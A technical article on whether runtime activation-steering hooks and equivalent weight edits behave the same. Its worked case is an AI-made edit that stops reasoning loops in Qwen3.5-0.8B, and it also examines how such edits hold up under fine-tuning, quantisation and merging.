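In all five new arrangements, the vectors' effects followed the old option letters more than the options' meaning. A component with 15.4% of each vector's squared length, chosen because it strongly affected the scores of the option letters, kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest of the vector kept 1.0%. Vectors taken from the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options, had almost no letter effect.

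This does not always happen. When Gao, Peng and colleagues also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers, Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning of the options more than their labels. On Social Chemistry 101, another set of social judgements, the average effect followed the meaning in all five new arrangements.

They also tested published vectors on two Llama-2 models, using both multiple-choice questions and free-form answers. The refusal vector had a large effect on the multiple-choice score but didn't increase refusals in free-form answers. The sycophancy vector increased sycophancy in free-form answers but slightly lowered the multiple-choice score.

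These experiments all used runtime edits, and the main one steered only one token position, so the results don't show how a weight edit would behave. But they show why a multiple-choice score is poor evidence that two versions agree. A runtime vector might make the model favour the letter C while a trained weight change makes it favour the meaning "expected", and a test with the original letters could give both the same score. Changing the letters and adding free-form questions would distinguish them. If the weight edit is an exact fold of the runtime vector, both versions will depend on the letters equally, so their agreement doesn't show that the edit works as intended.

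### What each disagreement suggests

The table lists the most likely cause of each pattern, starting with those that appear earliest in the tests.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Outputs differ at strength zero | Different software, number format or chat template |
| The runtime version matches the unedited model | The hook isn't running, for example because the engine replays a recorded graph |
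| The weight version matches the unedited model | Rounding erased the edit, the software ignored the bias, or it loaded the wrong checkpoint |
| The change appears one layer too early or too late | Layer numbers are off by one |
| The change has the right direction but the wrong size, by the same factor at every token | Wrong unit of strength, or a model that multiplies its block outputs |
| The change has the right direction, but its relative size varies between tokens | A rank-one change in place of a bias, normalisation after the block, or unequal router weights |
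| Activations match only at some tokens | The hook skips the prompt, the first token or the template, or the engine reuses an unsteered cache |
| Activations match at the first edited layer but not at later ones | A missing matrix, or scaling of the whole stream instead of each block's output |
| Fixed text matches, and generated texts first differ where two tokens are nearly tied | Rounding |
| Fixed text matches, but generated texts first differ at a large logit gap | The hook works differently during generation, or the cache is wrong |
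| Results depend on which version runs first | Shared cached prompts |
| Behaviour curves have the same shape but are stretched along the strength axis | One version is stronger than the other |
| Average scores match, but many individual results differ | Different effects that cancel out, or random sampling |
| Scores match with one set of answer labels but not with another | At least one version follows the labels instead of the meaning |

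## A worked comparison: stopping reasoning loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B

In November 2026 several researchers examined one small edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per activation. Between them they ran most of the comparisons described so far. In its "thinking" mode the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit.

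Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a Python session with Qwen's weights loaded and asked it to make the model better at mathematics. Astra could run the model on up to 50 batches of text but could not train it. It changed 64 columns of `down_proj` in each of layers 15 and 19. Each column has 1,024 entries, so Astra changed 131,072 weights, or about 0.016% of the model.

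| Measure | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 accuracy | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Its mathematics score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, calls this a fair negative control and agrees with Takehi and colleagues that the Qwen edit removes an obstacle and does not add mathematical ability.

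### The edit as a formula, and as a hook

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the method from Astra's published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. Taking the difference between the mean activations on the two kinds of text and scaling it to length one gave a direction u along which the residual stream moves when the model loops.

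Each column wⱼ of `down_proj` is the vector that one MLP neuron writes to the stream, and u·wⱼ is the part of it that points towards looping. Astra subtracted a multiple α of that part:

wⱼ′ = wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

With α = 1, this is projection. Astra's final edit used α = 6, so a column with a component of 1 along u ends up with 1 − 6 = −5. For the 64 chosen columns together, the edit is W′ = W − 6uuᵀW. Syed found that this formula fits the published weights to within 0.3%. The two layers use similar directions, with an absolute cosine of 0.85.

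The same edit can run as a hook. Let z be the vector that `down_proj` multiplies, with one entry for each of the MLP's 3,584 neurons, and let

s(z) = the sum of zⱼ(u·wⱼ) over the 64 chosen neurons

This is the amount that those neurons write along u at the current token. The edited MLP outputs Wz − 6s(z)u, so a hook that adds −6s(z)u to the original MLP's output at every token has the same effect as the edit, apart from rounding.

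Suppose Astra had chosen only two neurons, whose columns have components of 0.2 and −0.1 along u, and whose activities at some token are 1 and 0.5. Together they contribute 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 along u. The edit adds −0.9, which leaves −0.75, or −5 times the original amount. If both activities double, the amount the edit adds doubles too. If the other neurons contribute 0.4 along u, the edit changes the MLP's total from 0.55 to −0.35. The hook has to read z inside the MLP because the MLP's output contains only the total of 0.55, not the 0.15 that the edit multiplies.

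*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu et al., 2026) calls this a special case of context-dependent activation steering, with a fixed direction and a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. In weight form, it is the rank-one change ΔW = uvᵀ, which adds (v·z)u to the stream. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) likewise describes rank-one LoRA changes as steering vectors whose strength depends on the input.

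In Astra's edit, vⱼ is −6(u·wⱼ) for the chosen neurons and zero for the rest. Wang and colleagues kept u but trained a "sensing vector" to set the steering strength, and report that this improves the edit further. Any v applied to z gives an edit that folds exactly into `down_proj`, so such an improvement doesn't need a hook.

### Was this "native" weight editing?

Takehi and colleagues present the result as evidence that large language models can "natively" read and write network weights, well beyond what they would expect from humans or conventional algorithms. Some of their other experiments fit that description. In one, Astra received the raw weights of a small controller for a simulated car and a recording of one failure. The controller had failed in all 256 episodes. Astra made a single edit to 3.5% of the weights, without tools, and the controller then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

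Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that Astra read raw weights only in networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and ran the model on practice problems, as a human engineer would. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, describes a standard recipe for removing a behaviour, which Astra followed closely. The recipe is to write looping and non-looping texts, subtract their activations, find the weights that contribute most to the difference and trim them.

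The prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but did not explain how to fix it, so Astra chose the method, the texts, the layers and the columns. Honnibal agrees that AI models of a year or two earlier would have failed at all these tasks. But the critics are right that the edit is a form of steering. It scales part of an MLP's output along a difference-of-means direction, and making that change in the weights doesn't make it a different operation.

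### How Astra chose the strength and the columns

Finding u took Astra 15 minutes. Choosing the columns and the strength took about eight hours and 28 of its 50 runs. Astra tested each candidate on a fresh batch of training problems from GSM8K and MATH, and Barry lists the results.

| Columns edited per layer | α | A component of 1 along u becomes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | about 9% |
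| All 3,584 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| All 3,584 | 2 | −1 | 43% |
| All 3,584 | 3 | −2 | 48% |
| 64 | 6 | −5 | 55% |

About half of the final gain came from removing the direction, and the rest came from reversing it. The 64 columns were those that contributed most along u on looping text. Because the batches differed, chance could explain part of a gap such as 43% versus 48%, but the rise from 9% to 33% and beyond is too consistent for that.

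A control edit along a random direction scored 12.5%, little better than no edit. This is weaker evidence for Astra's choice of u than it seems, because a random edit may barely change the model unless it is scaled up to match the real edit.

The search may also have been lucky. Maier points out that Takehi and colleagues made only one run for each budget, and that larger budgets did not always help. With 25 batches, Astra's edit raised the MATH-500 score to only 14.1%, and the IFEval score was 39.9%, compared with 49.0% with 10 batches. In *Steering Out of the Loop*, Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) later gave a similar task to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which found different edits that raised MATH-500 scores by 35.1 and 25.7 points. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), a follow-up on a small vision-language model, lists further replications.

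#### The same choice as a linear program

Barry noticed that most of Astra's search amounted to choosing v in ΔW = uvᵀ. The edit should push looping tokens away from u and leave productive tokens alone. For a token with MLP activity z, the push is v·z, so both requirements are linear inequalities:

- On looping tokens, v·z should be at most −δ.
- On productive tokens, v·z should lie between −ε and ε.

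Among the vectors that meet these conditions, a linear program finds the one with the smallest total of |vⱼ|. Minimising this total tends to set most entries to exactly zero. For example, with two neurons, δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, a looping token might have activities (2, 1) and a productive token (0, 1). The best v is then (−0.5, 0), which pushes the looping token by −1 and the productive token by 0, and leaves the second neuron's column unedited. In the real problem no v satisfies every condition, so the program adds a penalty to the quantity it minimises for each violation.

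Barry labelled tokens from Qwen's own reasoning, solved the program, kept the eight columns with the largest effect in each layer, and solved it again. Each solve took about a minute on a GPU.

| Edit | Changed weights | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1% | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 68.2% | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's u | 16,291 | 69.6% | 51.7% | 59.7% |
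| Linear program, u from Qwen's own reasoning | 16,271 | 65.4% | 47.8% | 60.4% |

Changing an eighth as many weights gave about the same scores. For the last row, Barry used no text written by Astra, but labelled Qwen's reasoning as looping or productive with a simple repetition detector and took the difference between the two groups' averages. This version scored about 4 points lower on both mathematics tests. Wang and colleagues also found that Astra's short synthetic texts give a substantially better direction than real reasoning does. Barry's small gap suggests that a good choice of columns can make up for much of the difference.

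Barry also concludes that a steering vector "does the same job" as the edit. That isn't obvious from the formula, because Astra's push varies a lot from token to token, while a constant vector always subtracts the same amount. Syed measured the amount that the 64 neurons write along u and found that its standard deviation is slightly larger than its mean in both layers. The amount is also 40 to 56% larger on looping text than on finished text. In layer 15 it averages 0.098 on looping text and 0.063 on finished text, so the edit subtracts about 0.59 on looping text and 0.38 on finished text.

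### A bias hidden in constant channels

Syed's own edit tested whether ordinary training could also stop the loops, and Syed measured in detail how well constant vectors could replace the weight change. To make the edit, Syed had Qwen solve training problems from MATH with thinking off, kept the correct answers, rewrote them as finished reasoning, and trained only the weights with the largest gradients on this text.

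With a limit of 4,096 tokens, training 1,398 selected weights raised MATH-500 accuracy from 15.4% to 42.9%, while training 1,398 random weights raised it to only 16.3%. But training 139,750 random weights, about as many as Astra changed, raised it to 43.4%. So for this behaviour, an edit to 0.016% of the weights is not especially small, and which weights are changed matters only for much smaller edits.

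Of the 1,398 weights, 888 were in four columns of the attention output matrices in layers 0, 1 and 2. Each column multiplies one entry of z, and Syed calls each entry a channel. Each of these four channels has nearly the same value at every token.

| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, channel 1105 | 2.244 | 0.176 | 8% |
| Layer 0, channel 826 | −2.126 | 0.445 | 21% |
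| Layer 1, channel 1583 | −2.198 | 0.354 | 16% |
| Layer 2, channel 1492 | −2.688 | 0.067 | 2% |

In a typical channel of the same layers, the standard deviation is four to nine times the mean, so changing its column adds a push that keeps changing sign. Changing the column of a nearly constant channel works differently. If training adds Δ_c to column c, the layer's output changes by z_cΔ_c. When z_c stays close to its mean μ_c, that is almost the fixed vector μ_cΔ_c at every token. Summing over the edited channels in a layer gives the hidden bias:

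b = Σ μ_cΔ_c

Qwen3.5's linear layers have no bias terms. Syed explains the choice of columns by saying that training had to shift every token in the same way, towards finishing sooner, and that the easiest way to do this was through channels that were already constant.

The trick also works in reverse, to store an addition in a model without biases. Adding b/(−2.688) to the column of channel 1492 makes the model add approximately the vector b in layer 2. At tokens where the channel is within one standard deviation of its mean, the model adds between 0.975b and 1.025b. Finding such a channel only requires recording z on ordinary text and dividing each entry's mean by its standard deviation. Syed used 19 pieces of Qwen's reasoning for this. An edit for general use would need a broader sample, including system prompts and the first token, because a channel that is constant in mathematical reasoning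 may vary elsewhere.

### How closely three vectors match the weight edit

To test the explanation, Syed trained only the four columns (4,096 weights). The edited model scored 45.8% and 44.0% on MATH-500 in two samples, compared with about 20% after training four random columns in the same matrices. Syed then computed the hidden bias for each of the three layers and used hooks to add these vectors to the unedited model's attention outputs. The vectors had lengths of 0.23 to 0.28.

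On 38 fixed pieces of reasoning, Syed compared the next-token probabilities of two models with those of the weight-edited model.

| Compared with the edited weights | KL divergence, nats per token | Same top token |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.108 | 93.2% |
| Unedited model with three vectors | 0.010 | 98.1% |

The vectors removed about 91% of the KL divergence. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference, so the remaining 9% corresponds to a difference about 30% as large as the edit's effect. The top token still differed at 1.9% of positions. Rounding probably doesn't explain all of this, because Khan and R found about half that rate from rounding alone in the similarly small Qwen3-0.6B. The channels' variation around their means is a likely cause. These figures are good evidence that the four-column edit acts mostly, but not entirely, as a constant addition.

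Syed had all three versions answer the first 96 problems of MATH-500 to test whether small differences build up as the model writes, which a comparison on fixed text can't show.

| Version | Correct | Finished reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 11.5% | 1 of 96 |
| Edited weights | 42.7% | 69 of 96 |
| Unedited model with three vectors | 45.8% | 57 of 96 |

The unedited model got 11 answers right but finished only one, so the accuracy figure includes correct results in unfinished text. The vectors clearly work, leading the unedited model by 34 points, with a 95% interval of about 23 to 46.

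Whether they work as well as the weight edit is much less certain. The difference in accuracy is 3.1 points. If the two sets of answers were independent, its standard error would be

√(0.458 × 0.542/96 + 0.427 × 0.573/96) ≈ 0.072

or about 7 points, and the 95% interval would run from −11 to +17 points. Syed's statement that the vectors match the edit's accuracy is therefore true of the observed scores, but the data would also fit a loss of 10 points. Both versions answered the same problems, so a paired analysis would narrow the interval. If only one version were right on 20% of the problems, the interval would still extend about 9 points either way. Even all 500 problems would only bring that down to about 4.

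The model finished 12 fewer answers with the vectors, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the interval for the difference is about −26 to +1 points. Syed interprets the gap as a real shortfall, which is plausible but not established.

Another of Syed's measurements suggests how models could agree closely on fixed text but differ in how often they finish. Syed gave the unedited model reasoning that the edited model had finished. In 94% of cases, the unedited model also gave the end-of-reasoning marker a probability above one half at the point where the edited model had stopped. The unedited model can stop when given a finished solution, but it rarely reaches one itself. The edit works mainly by changing the text before that point, so small differences in probability along the way may determine whether an answer finishes.

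#### All three vectors in one layer

An addition made in layer 0 stays in the running sum through later layers, so Syed tested whether one column there could hold all three vectors. Accuracy fell to 21.2% and 20.4% in two samples, and the model finished 41 and 29 of 500 answers, compared with 347 and 335 when each vector stayed in its own layer.

Both versions add the same total to the stream by the end of layer 2, but the blocks in between receive different inputs. With everything in layer 0, layer 1 receives an added vector that may be about three times as long as in the working version, and receives it too early. Syed doesn't know exactly why placement matters so much. The failed version departs from the exact fold for addition, which puts each vector into the layer where the hook added it.

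The effect isn't proportional to the edit's strength here either. Syed split the 1,398-weight edit into the 888 weights in the four constant columns and the 510 elsewhere. The model finished about 65 of 500 answers with either part alone, but about 342 with both. Halving such an edit could therefore remove far more than half of its effect. Syed's test with constant vectors covered only the four-column edit, so it's unknown whether the other 510 weights also act as a constant.

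### The token budget reverses the ranking

Syed also compared the 1,398-weight edit with Astra's edit under the settings that Takehi and colleagues used. In the table, an answer counts as correct only if the model finished it. The scores for the smaller limit of 4,096 tokens come from the same answers, counting only those that finished within that limit.

| Measure on MATH-500 | Astra's edit | Syed's 1,398-weight edit |
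|---|---|---|
| Correct within 4,096 tokens | 6.7% | 39.5% |
| Correct within 32,768 tokens | 52.1% | 45.7% |
| Finished within 32,768 tokens | 67.8% | 87.6% |
| Finished answers that are correct | 76.8% | 52.2% |
| Average tokens per answer | 21,966 | 6,861 |

Syed's edit looks six times as good as Astra's when tested at 4,096 tokens, but Astra's looks better at 32,768. The ranking changes somewhere between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Syed's edit makes the model stop early, often with a wrong answer, while Astra's lets it reason for a long time, usually to a correct answer if it finishes.

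The edits also act along nearly perpendicular directions. On looping text, Astra's edit lowers the cosine between the residual stream and u from 0.214 to 0.065 in layer 15, whereas Syed's edit leaves it at 0.206. Two edits can stop the same loops through different mechanisms. A tight token limit can also distort a comparison between a hook and a weight edit by turning a slight difference in answer length into a difference in accuracy.

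Since the edits fail in opposite ways, Syed combined them. With both at full strength, Astra's edit plus a larger trained edit (139,750 weights) scored 49.7%, less than Astra's edit alone. With the trained edit at half strength, the combination scored 62.2% and used about half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. Syed picked the best of three strengths on the test problems themselves, so 62.2% is probably a little high, but quarter strength also scored 59.8%.

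### How much changed sampling settings recover

Takehi and colleagues used the same sampling settings before and after the edit, so the changed weights caused the rise from 7.9% to 48.1%. But those settings were unusually bad for the unedited model. Thinking was on, and the temperature was 0.6 instead of the 1.0 the model card recommends. (A lower temperature makes the model choose its most probable tokens more often.) According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), Qwen ships with thinking off by default, and the unedited model scored 44 to 52% in an independent re-run in that mode with the same token limit.

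Yang and colleagues tested this more thoroughly. They kept the weights fixed and changed only how the model generates text. Budget forcing, one of the methods in the table, ends the reasoning after 8,192 tokens and makes the model answer.

| Model and settings | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, settings of Takehi and colleagues | 7.6% | 13.7% |
| Unedited, temperature 1.0 | 17.6% | 33.2% |
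| Unedited, repetition penalty | 22.8% | 43.1% |
| Unedited, budget forcing | 33.4% | 53.7% |
| Unedited, thinking off | 48.6% | 58.1% |
| Astra's edit, settings of Takehi and colleagues | 51.7% | 67.6% |

Switching thinking off recovers 41 of the 44.1 points gained on MATH-500 (93%) and 82% of the gain on GSM8K. Raising the limit to 81,920 tokens hardly helps the unedited model, which still scores only 9.6%.

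For single answers, Yang and colleagues estimate that the edit still beats the best alternative setting by 3.1 points on MATH-500, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 5.6, and by 9.3 points on GSM8K. But it uses 2.6 times as many tokens as thinking off on MATH-500 and 7.8 times as many on GSM8K. A majority vote over four shorter answers with thinking off scored 56.1% on MATH-500, better than one answer from the edited model, without using more tokens. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, however, thinking off recovers only 56% of the gain, and the edit beats the vote by 5.5 points.

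Yang and colleagues also tested whether the edit lets the model solve problems that it otherwise couldn't. They took the 426 MATH-500 problems on which the unedited model hit the limit in all four attempts, and gave the unedited model 32 more attempts at each, spread across eight alternative settings. Of the edited model's correct answers on these 426 problems, 97.7% were to problems that the unedited model had solved at least once in those 32 attempts. The unedited model had failed all 32 attempts on 101 problems. When given 32 attempts at each of these, the edited model solved 36 of them, while the unedited model with thinking off solved 55 in 32 new attempts.

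The test can miss added ability. Yang and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on correct solutions from a much larger model, which should add some ability, but on MATH-500 that copy didn't beat the unedited model with thinking off either. The test did detect the copy's advantage on GSM8K, where Astra's edit again solved fewer of the hardest problems than the unedited model with thinking off. Syed's results also suggest that Astra's edit didn't add ability. With thinking off, and so without the loops, the edit scored 37.2% on MATH-500 and the unedited model 41.0%.

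Scores for the edit also vary between test setups. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the edited weights bit for bit and measured 51.7%, up from the originally published 48.1% (95% interval for the gap: 1.7 to 5.5 points). The edited model's card lists 51.0%. Scores for identical weights can therefore differ by more than the edit's 3.1-point lead over turning thinking off. Someone who ran Astra's edit as a hook, got 51%, and compared it with the published 48.1% for the weights could easily mistake a difference in serving software for a difference between the hook and the weight edit.

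## Checking a built-in edit after further training

A runtime edit and a weight edit that give the same results now can give different results after further training. The weight edit is present during that training, so the model's other weights can adjust to it. The hook that applies the runtime edit is normally off during training, and the user switches it back on afterwards.

Suppose a model's answers average 100 tokens, an edit shortens them by 40, and the training examples also average 100 tokens. The edited model starts at 60 tokens, so training changes its other weights until the answers average 100, even if the edit itself stays the same. Training doesn't change the unedited model's average length, because it already matches the examples. If the effects of training and the edit add up, applying the edit to this second model with a hook after training gives 60 tokens, while the weight-edited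 model gives 100.

### How well a brevity edit lasts

Glass and colleagues further trained all the parameters of the five models they had edited for brevity, in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to reproduce about 262,000 example answers from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models wrote their own answers to prompts from an Anthropic dataset, and a separate model trained on human preferences scored them. The table gives the average answer length in tokens on 300 prompts.

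| Model | Unedited | Edited | Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

To compare models with different starting lengths, Glass and colleagues define preservation:

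P = (unedited length − length after training) / (unedited length − edited length)

A value of 1 means that all of the shortening remains, and 0 means that answers are back to their original length. Above 1, training has shortened them further. For Qwen3-14B after supervised fine-tuning,

P = (30.8 − 26.8) / (30.8 − 17.1) = 0.29

Preservation in the other models ranges from 1.22 for Llama-3-8B to −0.03 for SOLAR, whose answers ended up slightly longer than before the edit. After RLHF, it is between 0.95 and 1.13 for all five models.

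Preservation exaggerates changes in length for models whose answers the edit shortened only a little. Qwen's answers grew by 9.7 tokens, which erased 71% of the edit's effect. The same growth in Llama-3.1-8B would have erased only 11%. This is also why the mean preservation after supervised fine-tuning is 0.73, although preservation calculated from the mean lengths in the table is 0.83.

The results don't show which kind of training is safer for a steering edit, because the two used different data and supervised fine-tuning ran for more than twice as many steps, at ten times the learning rate. Glass and colleagues attribute the losses to training data that oppose the edited behaviour. Their second edit, which weakened refusals, fits this explanation, since it lost much more of its effect when the training examples included refusals. But the loss must also depend on the model, because the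 same examples left the brevity effect intact in three Llama models and removed it in SOLAR.

#### The missing baseline

The preservation formula compares the trained model with the original unedited one, so it also counts any change in length that training would have caused without the edit. Glass and colleagues checked this for RLHF by training the unedited models in the same way, which shortened their answers from an average of 107.8 tokens to 95.9. The edit therefore shortened answers by 47.1 tokens before RLHF (107.8 − 60.7) and by 36.5 tokens after it (95.9 − 59.4), or 77% of the original effect. The mean preservation of 1.03 does not reflect this loss. For Llama-3.1-8B, preservation is 1.09, but the edit's effect fell from 84.7 to 53.9 tokens.

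Glass and colleagues do not report how long the unedited SOLAR model's answers were after supervised fine-tuning. If they had grown to 180 tokens under the same training, the edit would still have shortened answers by about 52 tokens, almost as much as at the start. If they had stayed near 126 tokens, the effect would have disappeared. Measuring durability therefore requires training an unedited copy as well.

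It is also unknown how much the results vary between training runs. The 95% interval for Qwen's preservation, 0.20 to 0.36, accounts only for the choice of test prompts. Glass and colleagues repeated training for only one condition, which involved the refusal edit, and found little variation there.

### Behaviour can return while the edit stays in place

When the brevity effect disappeared, training had not removed the edit from the weights. To measure this, Glass and colleagues looked at dᵀW, a row of numbers that determines how strongly each entry of a matrix's input writes along the direction d. They defined a recovery ratio from the length of this row:

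ρ = (‖dᵀW_trained‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

A ρ of 0 means the matrices write along d as strongly as they did just after the edit, and a ρ of 1 means they are back to their original strength. Across 20 runs covering both targets, ρ averaged 0.004, so training restored 0.4% of the original strength on average. In the brevity runs, it never restored more than 0.1%.

Length alone could miss a change, though. Suppose the original row is (3, 4) and the edit amplifies it by half to (4.5, 6), which has length 7.5. If training turned this into (6, 4.5), the length would still be 7.5 and ρ would be 0, although the matrix would respond differently to its input. Glass and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the edit the training update cancels:

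reversal = −(U · E) / ‖E‖²

Here E is the change made by the edit and U is the change made by training. In the example, E is (1.5, 2) and U is (1.5, −1.5), so the reversal is 0.75/6.25, or 12%. In the real runs, the reversal averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%.

The training updates were small, which makes an intact edit less surprising. In the brevity runs with supervised fine-tuning, the update along d was on average 1.35% as large as the original row. If an edit had amplified the row by half, an update of that size working entirely against it would have undone less than 3% of the edit. Such small changes to the weights were still enough to bring long answers back in SOLAR, which is more informative than the edit staying intact.

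Glass and colleagues suggest that the models learned to reach the old behaviour by other pathways, but they didn't trace any. They measured only the two kinds of matrix they had edited, so the changes that mattered could be in attention's query, key and value matrices or in the embedding. They also expect that steering along the same direction again would no longer work once the old behaviour has returned, but they haven't tested this.

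Checking the weights can therefore show that a file contains the edit, but not that the edit still works. For example, SOLAR would pass this check even while generating 128-token answers.

Freezing the edited layers during further training may protect the edit. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied a related case, edits that change a fact a model has learned. They found that fine-tuning makes models forget edited facts more readily than facts from pretraining, and that freezing the layers associated with the edit improves retention considerably. Freezing may help less with steering, because training barely changed the edit in the brevity experiment.

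Fine-tuning can strengthen edited facts as well as weaken them, and it's hard to predict which will happen without testing. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), full fine-tuning on unrelated data raised the success rate of 1,000 edits to GPT2-XL by 3.37 percentage points.

Glass and colleagues built in only scaling and projection edits, so their results don't cover a steering vector stored in a bias. Full fine-tuning can change both that bias and the weights around it. LoRA normally doesn't change biases, but it can change how later layers respond to them. Glass and colleagues expect edits to stay in place under LoRA too, but they tested only full fine-tuning.

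### Using an old vector on a fine-tuned model

Glass and colleagues recommend runtime steering where hooks are available, because a user can recompute the vector after fine-tuning. This may be unnecessary, since several studies found that a vector from one version of a model still works in another.

Sinii and colleagues report the clearest numbers. They used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer to improve performance in mathematics, then moved the vectors between related models. In the table, 1 is the gain a model gets from vectors trained on it directly, and 0 is no gain.

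| Family | Base model's vectors in the instruction-tuned model | Base model's vectors in the mathematics model | Instruction-tuned model's vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | – | 0.28 |

The first two columns are the most relevant because they follow the order of development, in which the vector is made before the further training. Instruction tuning preserved 55 to 94% of the gain, while specialised training on mathematics preserved about a third. Transfer between two specialised versions can do harm, as when vectors from the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model made the instruction-tuned one worse, with a score of −0.34. Because the vectors are constant, these figures also hold for biases added to the fine-tuned model.

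Vectors for style and personality also transfer between versions of a model. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), vectors optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat with English data still steered a version that other developers had fine-tuned on Chinese instructions with LoRA, even when the prompts were in Chinese. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B to its base model. A conciseness vector shortened the base model's answers, and higher strengths shortened them more. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a conciseness vector would survive later fine-tuning.

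In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour from base checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training. They then added the vectors to later versions of the model during generation. The vectors still steered the finished model, but supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of the impolite vector, and the evil and sycophantic vectors weakened only after preference training. In a second model, Apertus-8B, evil vectors extracted from checkpoints before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect after instruction tuning.

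Moskvoretskii and colleagues set each strength as a fraction of the steered model's own activation length, which affects comparisons between runtime and built-in steering. If training raises the typical activation length from 10 to 12, a runtime vector set to half that length grows from 5 to 6, while a vector stored in a bias before training stays at about 5 unless training changes it.

#### Similar vectors and similar effects

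The cosine similarity between the old vector and one from the new model is quick to compute, but it poorly predicts whether the old vector will work. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) compared directions for using analogies in base models and their instruction-tuned versions. At the best-matching layers, the cosine was above 0.93 in the Qwen pairs but below 0.66 in the Gemma pairs. A low cosine doesn't rule out transfer, since the earliest persona vectors in OLMo-3 had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining and still steered the finished model.

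A high value doesn't guarantee an effect either. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model stops partway through its reasoning and tries another approach. They used the same texts to compute one vector from Llama-3.1-8B and another from a version fine-tuned for reasoning. The vectors had a cosine of about 0.74 and produced backtracking about equally well in the reasoning model, but neither did so in the base model. Fine-tuning had changed how the model used the direction, so a vector that has no effect now could have a strong one after further training.

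None of these studies also trained a model with the same edit already in its weights. No one has yet measured how far the built-in edit and inference-time steering diverge under identical training.

### Quantisation and merging

Quantisation changes a model without training it. Glass and colleagues didn't test it, but they note earlier evidence that it can restore knowledge developers had tried to remove. The direct evidence on steering comes from runtime edits. Makarov found that edits against toxicity removed 88 to 92% of it in models compressed to 4 bits at the highest strength tested, including edits fitted at full precision. Compression alone made one of the unsteered models 12% more toxic. In *Steering Under Compression*, length steering broke down at about the same strengths at each precision, so the range used before quantisation is a good place to start searching for a new strength.

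Merging combines the weights of several models. No published work seems to measure how merging affects a steering edit in a model's weights. In the closest work, Kunda and colleagues merge trained LoRA changes first and then derive steering vectors from the result. Simple arithmetic still shows two ways a merge can alter an edit.

Merging can dilute an edit. Averaging an edited model equally with an unedited one halves the change to each weight. A bias of αd becomes αd/2, an amplification by 1.5 becomes about 1.25, and a projection removes only about half of the component.

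The second concerns changes trained on the unedited model and added after the edit, such as a LoRA adapter. Let U be the adapter's change to an output matrix W, and let M be the matrix that performs the edit.

- Adding the adapter to the edited weights gives MW + U.
- Running the hook on the unedited model with the adapter gives M(W + U) = MW + MU.

For addition, M leaves everything unchanged, so the hook and the weight edit are equal. For projection they differ, because the hook removes whatever the adapter writes along d and the weight edit doesn't. Merging the adapter before editing the weights makes them match again.

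### How to re-test each form

The same order works for fine-tuning. If you control the training, the easiest way to keep the two forms matched is to train the unedited model and build in the edit last. The behaviour still needs testing, because the trained model may respond differently to the same edit.

If a weight edit was already in place during training:

1. Train an unedited copy on the same data with the same settings.
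2. Check that the edit is still in the weights. This catches a wrong file or a diluted merge, but it says nothing about behaviour.
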